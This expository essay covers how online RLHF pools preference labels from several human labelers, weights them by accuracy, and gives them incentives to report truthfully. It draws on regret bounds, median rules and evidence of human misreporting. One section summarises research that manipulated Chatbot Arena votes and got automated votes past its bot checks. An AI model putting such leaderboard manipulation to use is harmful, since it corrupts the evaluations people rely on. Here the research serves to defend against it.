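# Aggregating feedback from sequential labelers and incentivising truthful reporting in online RLHF

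## How feedback is collected and pooled round by round

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. A developer shows people two responses to the same prompt, asks which is better, and adjusts the model to make responses like the preferred one more likely. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact or clarity. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

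The labelers who give feedback differ in knowledge and care, and they often disagree. A developer with several labelers has to combine their answers into one training signal and decide how much weight to give each labeler. If training runs in rounds, the developer can revise those weights as evidence builds up about who tends to be right. Labelers who know this may distort their answers to increase their own weight. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) proposed a rule meant to find the most accurate labeler while making the truth every labeler's best option. The rule draws on an older theory of prediction from self-interested sources, and Hao and Duan extended it in 2026.

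### From a comparison to a trained model

A newly pretrained language model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model prompted with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pretrained model gives the right name, then continues with loosely related web text. A model that has gone through RLHF and the other usual steps gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops. To produce this behavior, developers first fine-tune the model on example answers. They then collect comparisons between answers, because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

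Training on comparisons requires an assumption about what a comparison means. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

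Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. In the older form of RLHF, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to output these scores. The loss on each comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is small when the reward model scores the preferred response well above the rejected one. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for diverging from the original model. Without the penalty, the language model could start producing kinds of text that the reward model scores unreliably.

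Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without a separate reward model. For any reward function, the language model that best trades score against drift has a known mathematical form. Solving that form for the reward gives a log-ratio of probabilities plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), here for a single comparison:

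$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The preferred response is $y_w$ and the other is $y_l$. The model in training gives a response probability $\pi$, and a frozen reference copy gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The first log-ratio therefore measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred response, and the second measures the same for the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ scales these shifts. When $\beta$ is large, a small shift is enough to make the loss low, so the model stays near the reference. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the scaled log-ratios into the probability that the model's implied scores assign to the labeler's choice, and the negative logarithm makes the loss high when that probability is low.

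At the start, both ratios equal 1, so the difference is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The difference is then 0.139, the implied probability of the labeler's choice is 0.535, and the loss is 0.626. Training follows the gradient of this loss, which is steepest on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

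Reward model training and DPO both take a pair with a winner and a loser as input, which becomes awkward once several labelers have judged the same pair.

### Why the training runs in rounds

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name, describes collecting human comparisons in weekly batches rather than all at the outset, because training changes the model's responses. As the chat model improved, its responses became less like the text the reward model had been trained on, and the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly. Meta therefore collected new comparisons on the latest model's responses before each new round of tuning.

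Collecting feedback in rounds predates chat assistants. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers trained a reward model before reinforcement learning began, then retrained it 19 times during the process as new labels arrived. The new labels were important for summarization but not for simpler style tasks, so the benefit of working in rounds depends on the task.

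*RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a reproducible version of the loop. Each round updates the model on all comparisons so far, then collects new ones and adds them to the dataset. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) formalizes the same loop with T batches of a fixed size. Hao and Duan build on that formulation by using more than one labeler per pair and keeping a record of how each labeler has performed.

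### The three stages of a round

The system in the 2024 paper has N labelers and runs for T rounds, each of which might last a week. At the start of each round, the system draws a batch of prompts, generates two responses to each with the previous round's model, and sends every pair to every labeler. Each labeler forms a *belief*, the probability that the first response is better, and then submits a *report*, also a number between 0 and 1. The report can differ from the belief, which neither the system nor the other labelers can see. For example, a labeler who believes the probability is 0.7 may report 0.95.

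Pooling and training follow. The system keeps a number for each labeler, the labeler's *weight*, and takes the weighted average of the reports on each pair. With $q_i$ for the report of labeler $i$ and $w_i$ for that labeler's weight:

$$\text{pooled report} = \frac{w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2 + \dots + w_N q_N}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_N}$$

A labeler's effect on the pooled report depends on their *influence share*, which is their own weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Doubling every weight therefore leaves the pooled report unchanged. Every labeler starts with a weight of 1, so the first round uses the plain average.

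Take three labelers some way into the process, and a round with two pairs:

| Labeler | Weight | Influence share | Report on pair 1 | Report on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 53% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 33% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 13% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Plain average | | | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.71 | 0.47 |

For pair 1, the weighted sum is 0.72 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 1.06. Dividing by the total weight of 1.5 gives a pooled report of 0.71, which is closer to A than an unweighted average would be.

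The system then trains the model with DPO on the pooled reports. For this step, Hao and Duan give the ordinary DPO loss, which takes a winner and a loser rather than a number like 0.71. A system could round, calling the first response the winner whenever the pooled report exceeds one half. In the example, the reweighting would then have no effect, because the plain and weighted averages fall on the same side of one half for both pairs.

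Training can also use the pooled probability itself. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes a variant called conservative DPO, which weights the loss for each possible winner by its pooled probability and adds the two. For pair 1, that means 0.71 times the loss with the first response as winner plus 0.29 times the loss with the second, so training pushes the model's implied preference towards 0.71 instead of 1. Picking the first response as winner with probability 0.71 gives the same loss on average. The paper's own variant multiplies the difference inside $\sigma$ by twice the probability minus one, which is 0.41 for pair 1 and only about 0.05 in size for pair 2, so near-ties barely move the model. In the paper's experiments, on labels simulated with a language model, this worked better than conservative DPO when most labels showed only modest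 confidence. How much a labeler's weight affects the finished model therefore depends partly on how training uses the pooled probability, which the three-stage protocol does not specify.

At the end of the round, the system receives a *checked outcome* for each pair, which is 1 if the first response was better and 0 otherwise. It compares every report with the outcome and reduces each labeler's weight for the next round by an amount that grows with the squared error.

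### Regret

To judge a weighting rule one needs a standard, and the standard in this literature is *regret*. It is the system's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the single labeler who, looking back, did best:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{system's error in round } t \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{labeler } i\text{'s error in round } t$$

The error in a round is the squared distance between a probability and the checked outcome, averaged over the round's pairs. If the outcomes in the example are 1 for pair 1 and 0 for pair 2, and all three labelers reported their beliefs, the errors are 0.185 for A, 0.125 for B and 0.40 for C. B did best, although A carried the most weight. The weighted average has an error of 0.155 and so a regret of 0.03 for this round alone. The plain average has an error of 0.188 and a regret of 0.063.

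The aim is *sublinear* regret, meaning that average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Zero regret isn't a realistic aim because nobody knows at the start which labeler will turn out best. If total regret equaled the square root of T, it would be 10 after 100 rounds (0.1 per round) and 100 after 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round). If it grew in proportion to T, the average loss relative to the best labeler would stay the same however many rounds passed.

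To calculate regret, Hao and Duan compute the labelers' errors from what they believe and the system's error from what they report, so the system is compared with how well the best labeler would have done by reporting honestly. Regret can be negative, since an average of several labelers sometimes beats each of them. Low regret means only that the pooled reports are about as good as the best labeler's beliefs, so if every labeler judges badly, a system can have no regret and still produce poor labels. Regret also doesn't measure the language model, which enters the formula only by generating the responses.

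### One panel every round, or one labeler at a time

In the arrangement so far, the whole panel reports in every round, and the process is sequential in that the same people come back. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) also covers the case where the system can query only one labeler per round. The system picks that labeler at random, with a probability equal to the labeler's influence share, and uses the labeler's report as the training label without averaging. The paper considers this restriction because its labelers are phone users and radio devices. Each query uses money, battery and transmission capacity, and waiting for all of them to report would slow the updates.

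The two cases differ most in how fast the system learns about its labelers. With a full panel, the system can grade every labeler each time it checks an outcome, whereas with one query per round it can grade only the labeler it queried. In a pool of 50 labelers queried equally often, each is then graded once every 50 rounds on average.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses "sequential" in yet another sense, to mean updating the model after each pair. The paper uses large batches instead because updating a language model takes a lot of compute. Hao and Duan also use batches, whether the system queries all labelers or only one.

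### Where a checked outcome could come from

The scheme depends entirely on the third stage, because the system cannot compute errors or justify changing a weight without something to check reports against.

In the 2024 paper, the system checks labelers' feedback by putting the updated model into use and learning from customers' experience which response in each pair was preferable. The paper leaves open how this would work, which is a real difficulty because a customer of the updated model would ordinarily see one new response, and the developer would learn little from that about the two old ones the labelers compared. A developer could show customers the old pair and let them choose, roughly as in a screen Lambert reproduces, where ChatGPT offered a user two completions side by side. But then the labelers' feedback would be checked against one more person's preference. The labeler who best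 predicts customers' choices would gain weight, even if those choices reflect a liking for flattery.

The 2026 paper limits the claim to questions with a factual answer. In one example, the prompt is whether traffic data show congestion on a certain route between 5:20 and 5:40 p.m., and the two responses are that there is congestion and that the road is clear. Labelers judge from what they see on the road. Later the platform consults the California transport department's measurement system, which collects data from nearly 40,000 detectors embedded in the pavement and releases it to outside platforms only after a delay. In the other example, the question is whether a radio channel was idle at a given time and place. The platform can check this afterwards by decoding the short acknowledgment signals that receivers send back or by looking up the transmission in a spectrum database. Hao and Duan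 write that this kind of verification is unavailable in generic crowd work such as tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

That concession applies to much of what people use RLHF for. For example, no measurement can settle whether a brisk or a warm reply is better for someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Lambert points out that the chosen response in a comparison is often just the better of the two rather than correct in any absolute sense, and that both may be right or both wrong. In MultiPref, a dataset with four labelers per pair, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that labelers disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of pairs, after setting aside those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Some of that disagreement must be carelessness, but where it reflects different tastes, "the most accurate labeler" has no clear meaning.

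At the other extreme, a computer can immediately check some questions, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. A developer can build these comparisons automatically, without labelers. The protocol fits best between the extremes, where there is a true answer but it becomes known too late to serve as the label, as with road traffic and radio channels. Probably few of the questions that matter for a general-purpose assistant are of this kind, though the number is unclear.

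### How developers collect and pool labels now

In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He notes that no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many teams use another language model as the judge and collect no human labels at all. The mix of human and machine labels used for the leading models is not public.

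The available accounts confirm that feedback is collected in rounds. Lambert describes a typical data vendor contract as delivering weekly batches over about six weeks. The early weeks go largely to calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of those batches. Collection for Llama 2 went through 14 stages. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on improving chat models in production, describes retraining the reward model as each new batch of comparisons came in. Each retraining improved accuracy on the newest batch but did little for earlier ones, which the developers took to mean that every batch held fairly distinct preferences. This matters for any scheme that tracks labelers' reputations, because a labeler's record on one batch is a guide to the next only if both require the same kind of judgment. Guarantees about what happens as the number of rounds, T, grows are also of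 limited use when T is 6 or 14.

Labelers rarely report probabilities. For *Llama 2*, each labeler wrote a prompt, chose one of two responses, and marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way and used the grades only to require a wider gap between the two responses' scores where the preference was strong. Other developers collect graded choices and then reduce them to a winner and a loser. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 labelers compared pairs of long research reports and could not declare a tie. The suggested time was 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and the developers flagged any pair that a labeler finished in under three. Hao and Duan's protocol would need a different form, because a labeler cannot report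 a belief of 0.7 on this kind.

Hao and Duan state that current practice averages labelers' feedback with equal weights. This is roughly right about the weights, but developers combine equally weighted labels in different ways. The research-report project took a majority vote among at least three labelers per pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from NVIDIA, uses three to five labelers per item, each of whom gives a signed score for which response is better and by how much. The developers keep the three scores that agree most with one another, drop the item if even those differ by more than 2, and otherwise average them and round to a whole number. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and −2 would thus lose the −2 and come out as 1. The outlier gets a weight of zero for that item only, and the labeler returns at full weight on the next one. Whether a score is kept depends on its agreement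 with the other labelers' scores, and there is no outcome to check it against.

Often a pair has only one label, so there is nothing to pool. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a pair may have just one binary label where human labels are expensive. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used four preference datasets, and in one of them the original collectors had assigned most comparisons only one labeler each. Such data leaves no choice between equal and unequal weights within a pair, and the version of the protocol with one labeler per round fits it better.

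Reweighting also requires repeated feedback that can be traced to each labeler. *Whose Gold?* (2026) searched for preference datasets that keep each labeler's labels and found few. HelpSteer2, a predecessor of the NVIDIA dataset, provides combined scores without labeler identities. Another dataset, PRISM, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. In a corpus that does keep individual labels, the two expert labelers on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking convention decided the "majority" label on about half the items.

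## What labelers gain by misreporting, and the evidence that they do

Labelers can have several reasons to misreport what they believe. Models of strategic labelers differ mainly in which reason they assume, and a rule that removes one reason may not remove the others.

### What the labeler is after

Some labelers may care about the finished model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each labeler has a private reward function and wants the trained model to score well on it. Such a labeler might misreport to make the model repeat a narrative they favor. The paper proves that, under one existing training method, a single such labeler can in the worst case bring average satisfaction with the model close to zero when it could have been close to the maximum. In the paper's example, the labeler disagrees strongly with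 all the others and overstates a preference about a feature of the responses that nobody, including the labeler, cares about.

Removing this motive can greatly reduce labelers' average satisfaction with the trained model. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method strategyproof if honesty is a best option for every labeler, whatever the others submit. They proved that with k labelers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the achievable average satisfaction, however much data it has. The proof treats training as an election and applies a classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Their method avoids this result by assuming that training can adjust each relevant feature of the model's behavior independently, and by taking medians across labelers, but it makes honesty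 only approximately the best option.

Other labelers may care about their standing. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) uses the example of FiveThirtyEight, a website that averaged election polls, with more weight on pollsters with good records, and published its ratings of them. A pollster with a poor rating can lose business, so it might shade a poll to protect its rating even if it doesn't care who wins the election. The paper doesn't show that any pollster did so. The remedy for this motive is to score labelers so that the honest report earns the highest expected weight.

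A poorly chosen score can encourage the misreporting it was meant to prevent. Hao and Duan give an example with one pair of responses, in which a labeler gets a weight of 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the checked outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the labeler believes that the first response is better with probability 0.6. An honest report of 0.6 earns a weight of 0.5 if the first response is better and 0 if it isn't, for an expected weight of 0.3. A report of 0.8 earns a weight of 1 if the first response is better and 0 if it isn't, which doubles the expected weight to 0.6.

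Other labelers want to be paid for as little work as possible and don't care what the answer is. A score that rewards honesty helps here only if labelers value the weight it earns them. Under squared error, someone who hasn't read the responses and honestly reports 0.5 expects an error of 0.25, while someone who has studied them and honestly believes 0.9 expects 0.09. If that reduction in error is worth less to the labeler than ten minutes of reading, they will skip the reading and truthfully report 0.5. The usual remedy is to tie payment to the quality of the work, which raises the question of how to measure quality when nobody can check the answer.

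### The motive in Hao and Duan's model

In the 2024 paper, Hao and Duan describe labelers who want to pull the pooled report towards their own preferences, like a user who rates something 0 or 10 to move its average as far as possible. They infer that such a labeler wants a large weight, and define the labeler's payoff as the sum of their weights over all rounds. The truthfulness condition compares the expected value of this sum, which the 2026 paper writes into the definition:

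$$u_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_i^t\right]$$

The formula includes neither the pooled report nor the trained model. The stated motive is steering, but the formula describes a labeler who values weight for its own sake.

Wanting weight and wanting to steer often go together, since more weight gives a labeler more power to steer. But a labeler who wants to steer will at some point want to use that power. In the earlier example with three labelers, B believed 0.6 on the first pair and the pooled report was 0.71. To bring it down to 0.6, B would have had to report 0.28, which adds about 0.10 to B's expected squared error on that pair and so lowers B's later weight. A labeler who only wants weight would never do this, but one who wants to steer might, especially in the last round, when there is no later weight to lose. The last round's report has no effect on the formula, because reports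 from earlier rounds have already fixed every weight in the sum.

This difference explains how Hao and Duan can prove that their rule is both truthful and nearly as accurate as the best labeler, even though Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that honesty and good outcomes conflict. Hao and Duan's labelers have no stake in the outcome, and the system can check their reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe these labelers as trying to influence the estimated reward function rather than the final model, but the formula doesn't contain the estimated reward function either.

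In the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan say that labelers want "influence or payment" and use the weight to represent either. Payment fits the formula better, at least if pay rises in proportion to weight. They note that their rules remain truthful if the payoff is any increasing function of the expected total weight, but that the argument doesn't extend to payoffs that depend on the path the weight takes. An example would be a labeler who is paid only in rounds when their weight is above some cutoff. The formula also adds up raw weights, although only a labeler's influence share moves the pooled report, and this matters once labelers compete.

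### Bad reports without a strategy

A report can be misleading even when the labeler has nothing to gain from it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In one classic study of political opinion, people answered the same questions months apart, and their answers on several issues were close to random. Some labelers of model outputs give very different ratings to a routine greeting.

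Ghafouri and colleagues found that such errors are systematic, so averaging over more labelers would not remove them. Removing the least consistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Part of that shift may have occurred because people who answer inconsistently also hold different views from those who don't. Either way, a truthful mechanism would not have helped, because these labelers had no settled belief to report. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that the working conditions of paid labelers may also cause systematic error.

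Careful labelers also disagree. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024) recruited four computer science students with a keen interest in the subject, gave them guidelines and unlimited time, and had them judge answers to open questions such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the students scored between −0.12 and 0.27, depending on the models and the aspect of writing. Some disagreement of this sort arises because the question is ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one labeler and emotionally supportive to another. Both may answer consistently, so consistency checks won't reveal the misunderstanding, and giving less weight to labelers in the minority would hide it.

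Finally, someone may want to damage the model or plant a particular behavior in it. Kleine Buening and colleagues separate this adversarial case from the strategic one. Researchers who study the adversarial case typically assume that some fraction of the data is corrupt and look for training methods that tolerate the corruption, without considering what the attacker wants. An incentive to be honest does not deter someone who will accept lower pay or less weight on their reports to do harm. Weighting labelers by accuracy may still limit the damage if the attacker is wrong often enough to lose influence before doing much harm.

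### Weather forecasters and the wet bias

Hao and Duan cite the "wet bias" as evidence that people misreport. They describe a weather forecaster who deliberately exaggerates the chance of rain to have more influence on a system's final prediction. The data come from Bickel and Kim (2008). *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* compared 169,163 forecasts from The Weather Channel's website with recorded rainfall at 42 places in the United States over 14 months. When the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, while rain fell in 18.0% of cases. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right.

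Bickel and Kim suggest a mundane explanation based on how the channel edited its forecasts. Its meteorologists edited a verbal forecast rather than entering probabilities, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that fit the new words. Anything up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated all low probabilities as much the same. Bickel and Kim did find that human editing introduced the bias in the low forecasts, though it also made the forecasts more accurate overall. But forecasts eight days ahead, which people rarely edited, overstated the chance of precipitation by 5.2 percentage points on average, the same as same-day forecasts. A later paper by Bickel, Floehr and Kim, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, attributes the channel's performance to its "forecasting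 policies and tools".

Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite the same study for another motive. They say forecasters overstate small chances of rain because people don't like to be surprised by it. That is plausible for a commercial channel, but Bickel and Kim didn't test any motive, and they didn't study a system that pools forecasters and gives them weights. Such a system would have penalized the bias if it scored by squared error, since reporting 20% when the true chance is 5.5% adds 0.021 to the expected error. The wet bias shows that an experienced source can publish badly skewed probabilities for months, but it is hardly evidence that anyone exaggerates to be given more weight.

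### False answers on Mechanical Turk

The evidence that people lie for money is much better. Most of it comes from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, where researchers often recruit people with particular characteristics and rely on them to report those characteristics truthfully. Across four studies, *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) found that a substantial number of participants misrepresented details such as their demographics or the products they owned in order to qualify. Some had read the criteria in the study itself, and others had inferred them after being turned away.

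Although most answers to screening questions were honest, impostors can still make up most of a study's participants. If 20 people in 1,000 have the required trait and 5% of the other 980 falsely claim it, the study gets 49 impostors and 20 genuine participants. The review *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* cites studies by Wessling, Huber and Netzer in which probable impostors made up between 24% and 83% of respondents. In one example, almost 900 people began a study for those who had written more than ten Yelp reviews, and all but 33 dropped out when asked for a screenshot as proof. Some of those who dropped out may have been eligible but found the request intrusive.

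Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) studied lies about location in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*. In a survey that paid $0.75 and was open only to people in the United States, they flagged 16.7% of the 576 respondents for connecting from abroad or through a service that masks location. Of those using such a service, 23.9% failed at least one quality check, compared with 2.8% of unflagged respondents. Those using a masking service also spent more than four times as long on political knowledge questions that they had been told not to look up, which suggests that many did look them up. Kay (2025) concluded from a study of careless and invalid answers that data from MTurk "simply cannot be trusted".

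A randomized experiment outside Mechanical Turk isolates the effect of the incentive. Langkammer reports for the Penn Memory Center that researchers offered people payment for a survey that required a particular flu vaccination status, and paid a control group whatever their status. Comparing the two groups implied that between 10.5% and 22.8% of participants lied to qualify. One of the researchers says in Penn LDI's *Payment Lying and Research Eligibility* that the team saw no evidence that these lies affected answers to the rest of the survey. So a person who lies to qualify may still do the task honestly, although the respondents whom Kennedy and colleagues flagged often did it badly.

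Hao and Duan cite the Mechanical Turk findings as evidence that people seek access to better-paid tasks, or weight in them. The findings support the claim about access. A false answer to a screening question benefits the worker immediately, and usually nobody checks it. In Hao and Duan's protocol, labelers already have access to the task, and every report is checked against an outcome. An experiment with virtual dice is somewhat closer to this setting, because the report determined the pay. According to the same review, Mechanical Turk participants misreported their rolls even for small sums. But nobody compared individual reports with the actual rolls, so the dishonesty was visible only in the overall distribution.

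### Votes on public model rankings

Public chatbot rankings are the closest parallel to preference labeling in which outsiders have an obvious stake in the results. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see two anonymous responses to their own prompt and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to manipulate the ranking.

Zhao and colleagues simulated the effect of bad votes using 55,000 published votes. When they replaced 10% with random votes, as apathetic visitors might cast, two of the three models they tracked moved by five places. When they instead made 10% deliberately favor one of the three models, that model gained at least four places, whichever one they chose. They also got automated votes past the live site's bot checks in October 2024, casting only ties so as not to distort the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating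 Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates from an offline simulation that changing the ranking would take roughly a thousand votes if the site had no defenses. The researchers then worked with the site's developers on measures that make this considerably harder. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists several safeguards already in use, such as limits on votes per address, and warns that telling developers when testing of their model begins may make manipulation easier.

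All of this shows that the ranking is vulnerable, but not how many real votes are dishonest. Zhao and colleagues write that no study has examined the incentives or behavior of ordinary voters, so they could not estimate even the share who vote at random. The motive for voting dishonestly would be to steer the ranking, because voting well doesn't give a voter more weight on the site.

### Exaggerating to gain weight

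There appears to be no field study of labelers who exaggerate their reports to gain weight in an RLHF pipeline. One reason is that labelers have had little opportunity to do so, since pipelines usually weight them equally and don't ask them for probabilities. The lack of evidence is therefore a poor guide to how labelers would behave if weights determined their pay.

Such behavior would also be hard to recognize. A labeler who believes 0.7 and reports 0.95 to gain weight leaves the same record as one who is honestly overconfident, since both are right about 70% of the time. To tell them apart, a developer could have labelers report probabilities on the same kinds of pairs, tell a randomly chosen half that their accuracy will determine their future weight and pay, and compare the two groups' reports. Repeating this with several scoring rules would also show whether labelers notice which rules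 reward exaggeration. The rules are not obvious to a casual reader, and a labeler who doesn't understand one may well report honestly under a rule that rewards exaggeration or try to game one that rewards honesty.

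## Averages, medians and other rules that keep no record of accuracy

The simplest pooling rules combine the reports on each pair of responses without using what earlier pairs revealed about the labelers. Some average the reports, some take the median, and some count votes. None of them requires checking the reports against an outcome, so a developer can use them for questions of taste as well as fact.

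### Exaggeration under equal averaging

When a system averages the reports of N labelers with equal weight, changing one report moves the average by only 1/N as much. A labeler who wants the average to match their own belief therefore has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose four of five labelers report 0.4 and the fifth believes 0.6. If the fifth reports honestly, the average is (4 × 0.4 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.44. If they report 1 instead, the average is 0.52, which is closer to 0.6. If the system rounds the average to pick a winner, the false report also changes which response wins.

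The fifth labeler would have to report 1.4 to bring the pooled report to 0.6, which is outside the allowed range. With only one other labeler, reporting 0.4, a report of 0.8 would have been enough. Labelers therefore have to exaggerate more on larger panels, and on a panel of any size, most labelers who disagree with the average would do best to report 0 or 1.

The other four can misreport too. If they want a pooled report of 0.4 and expect the fifth labeler to report 1, they can each report 0.25, which brings the average back to 0.4. Nobody can then gain by changing their report, although all five reports are false.

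All this assumes that labelers want to steer the pooled report. Hao and Duan's labelers care only about their weight, so they gain nothing by lying under equal averaging, which gives everyone a weight of 1 whatever they report. Hao and Duan object to averaging because it can be much less accurate than the best labeler.

### When the average falls behind the best labeler

Hao and Duan prove in their 2024 paper that the regret of equal averaging can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In their example, one labeler's belief equals the checked outcome on every pair. That labeler's total loss is zero, so the regret equals the system's total loss. With N labelers, the perfect labeler adds no error to the average, so the distance between the pooled report and the outcome is (N − 1)/N times the average distance of the others. The proof assumes that the others are far enough off that the square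 of the pooled report's distance is at least 1/2 on every pair. Total loss after T rounds is then at least T/2, so the average regret per round never goes to zero.

The assumption requires at least four labelers, because with three the squared distance cannot exceed (2/3)², or about 0.44. The conclusion also holds for smaller panels, with a smaller constant. For example, if one of two labelers is always right and the other always wrong, the average is always 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25 in every round.

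This worst case is strange because, in a panel of five that meets the assumption, the other four labelers would be confidently wrong nearly every time, and a developer who noticed could reverse their answers. But regret grows linearly whenever one labeler stays more accurate than the average by some fixed margin, which also happens in less extreme cases. For example, if the other four know nothing and always report 0.5, the pooled report is 0.6 when the outcome is 1, and the loss is 0.16 per round.

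Often no labeler is. With $\bar q$ for the average of the reports $q_i$ and $p$ for the checked outcome, the average's error is

$$(\bar q - p)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (q_i - p)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (q_i - \bar q)^2$$

The first term is the error of a typical labeler, and the second measures how widely the reports are spread. The average's error is therefore never larger than a typical labeler's, and the gap grows as the labelers disagree more. On pair 1 of the earlier example, the reports were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and the outcome was 1. The typical error was 0.27 and the spread was 0.082, so the average had an error of 0.188. Labelers A and B still did better, with errors of 0.01 and 0.16.

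The average of the labelers' reports can be more accurate than any single labeler if their errors are independent. Suppose each of five labelers reports the true probability plus an independent error with a variance of 0.04, so they are typically off by about 0.2. Averaging divides that variance by five, to 0.008. Over many rounds, regret relative to the best single labeler then falls by about 0.032 per round. The average can be more accurate even when one labeler is clearly the most skilled. If that labeler's variance is 0.01 and the others' is still 0.04, the average has a variance of 0.0068. But if the others' variance is 0.09, the skilled labeler is more accurate, because the average has a variance of 0.0148.

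The case for equal averaging is stronger when labelers are similarly skilled and their errors are independent. Errors that many labelers share, such as a common misreading of the question, don't cancel. Hao and Duan prove that equal averaging has no guarantee against a bad panel, but they don't show that it does badly on a typical one.

### The median and Moulin's theorem

The usual remedy for exaggeration is to take the median, the report in the middle. Suppose five labelers believe 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If all are honest, the median is 0.5. The labeler at 0.7 wants a higher median, but reporting 0.8 or 1 leaves it at 0.5, and reporting anything below 0.5 lowers it. The labeler at 0.5 already has the result they want. No labeler can get a better result by lying, whatever the others report.

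The argument requires *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each labeler has an ideal value and likes a result less the further it is from that value in either direction. A labeler who wants the pooled probability to match their own belief has such preferences. Hao and Duan (2026) trace the result to Hervé Moulin's 1980 paper *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness*. They also note that when the median is used, no group of labelers can coordinate their lies so that all of them gain.

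Moulin also showed that a rule that uses only the reported ideal values and treats all N labelers alike is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the N reports and N + 1 fixed numbers, which the designer chooses in advance. With five labelers, setting three of the six fixed numbers to 0 and three to 1 gives the ordinary median, because they cancel out. Setting them to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives the result that equal averaging reaches when all labelers exaggerate as much as benefits them. For example, if three labelers believe 0.1 and two believe 0.9, under equal averaging the three report 0, the two report 1, and the average is 0.4. The median of their honest beliefs and the six fixed numbers is also 0.4, so the designer can get the same result without the labelers lying. The ordinary median of their beliefs is 0.1.

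With an even number of labelers, people usually average the two middle values to get the median. This restores the incentive to exaggerate, since with two labelers the result is the plain average. Hao and Duan avoid the problem by taking the lower of the two middle values.

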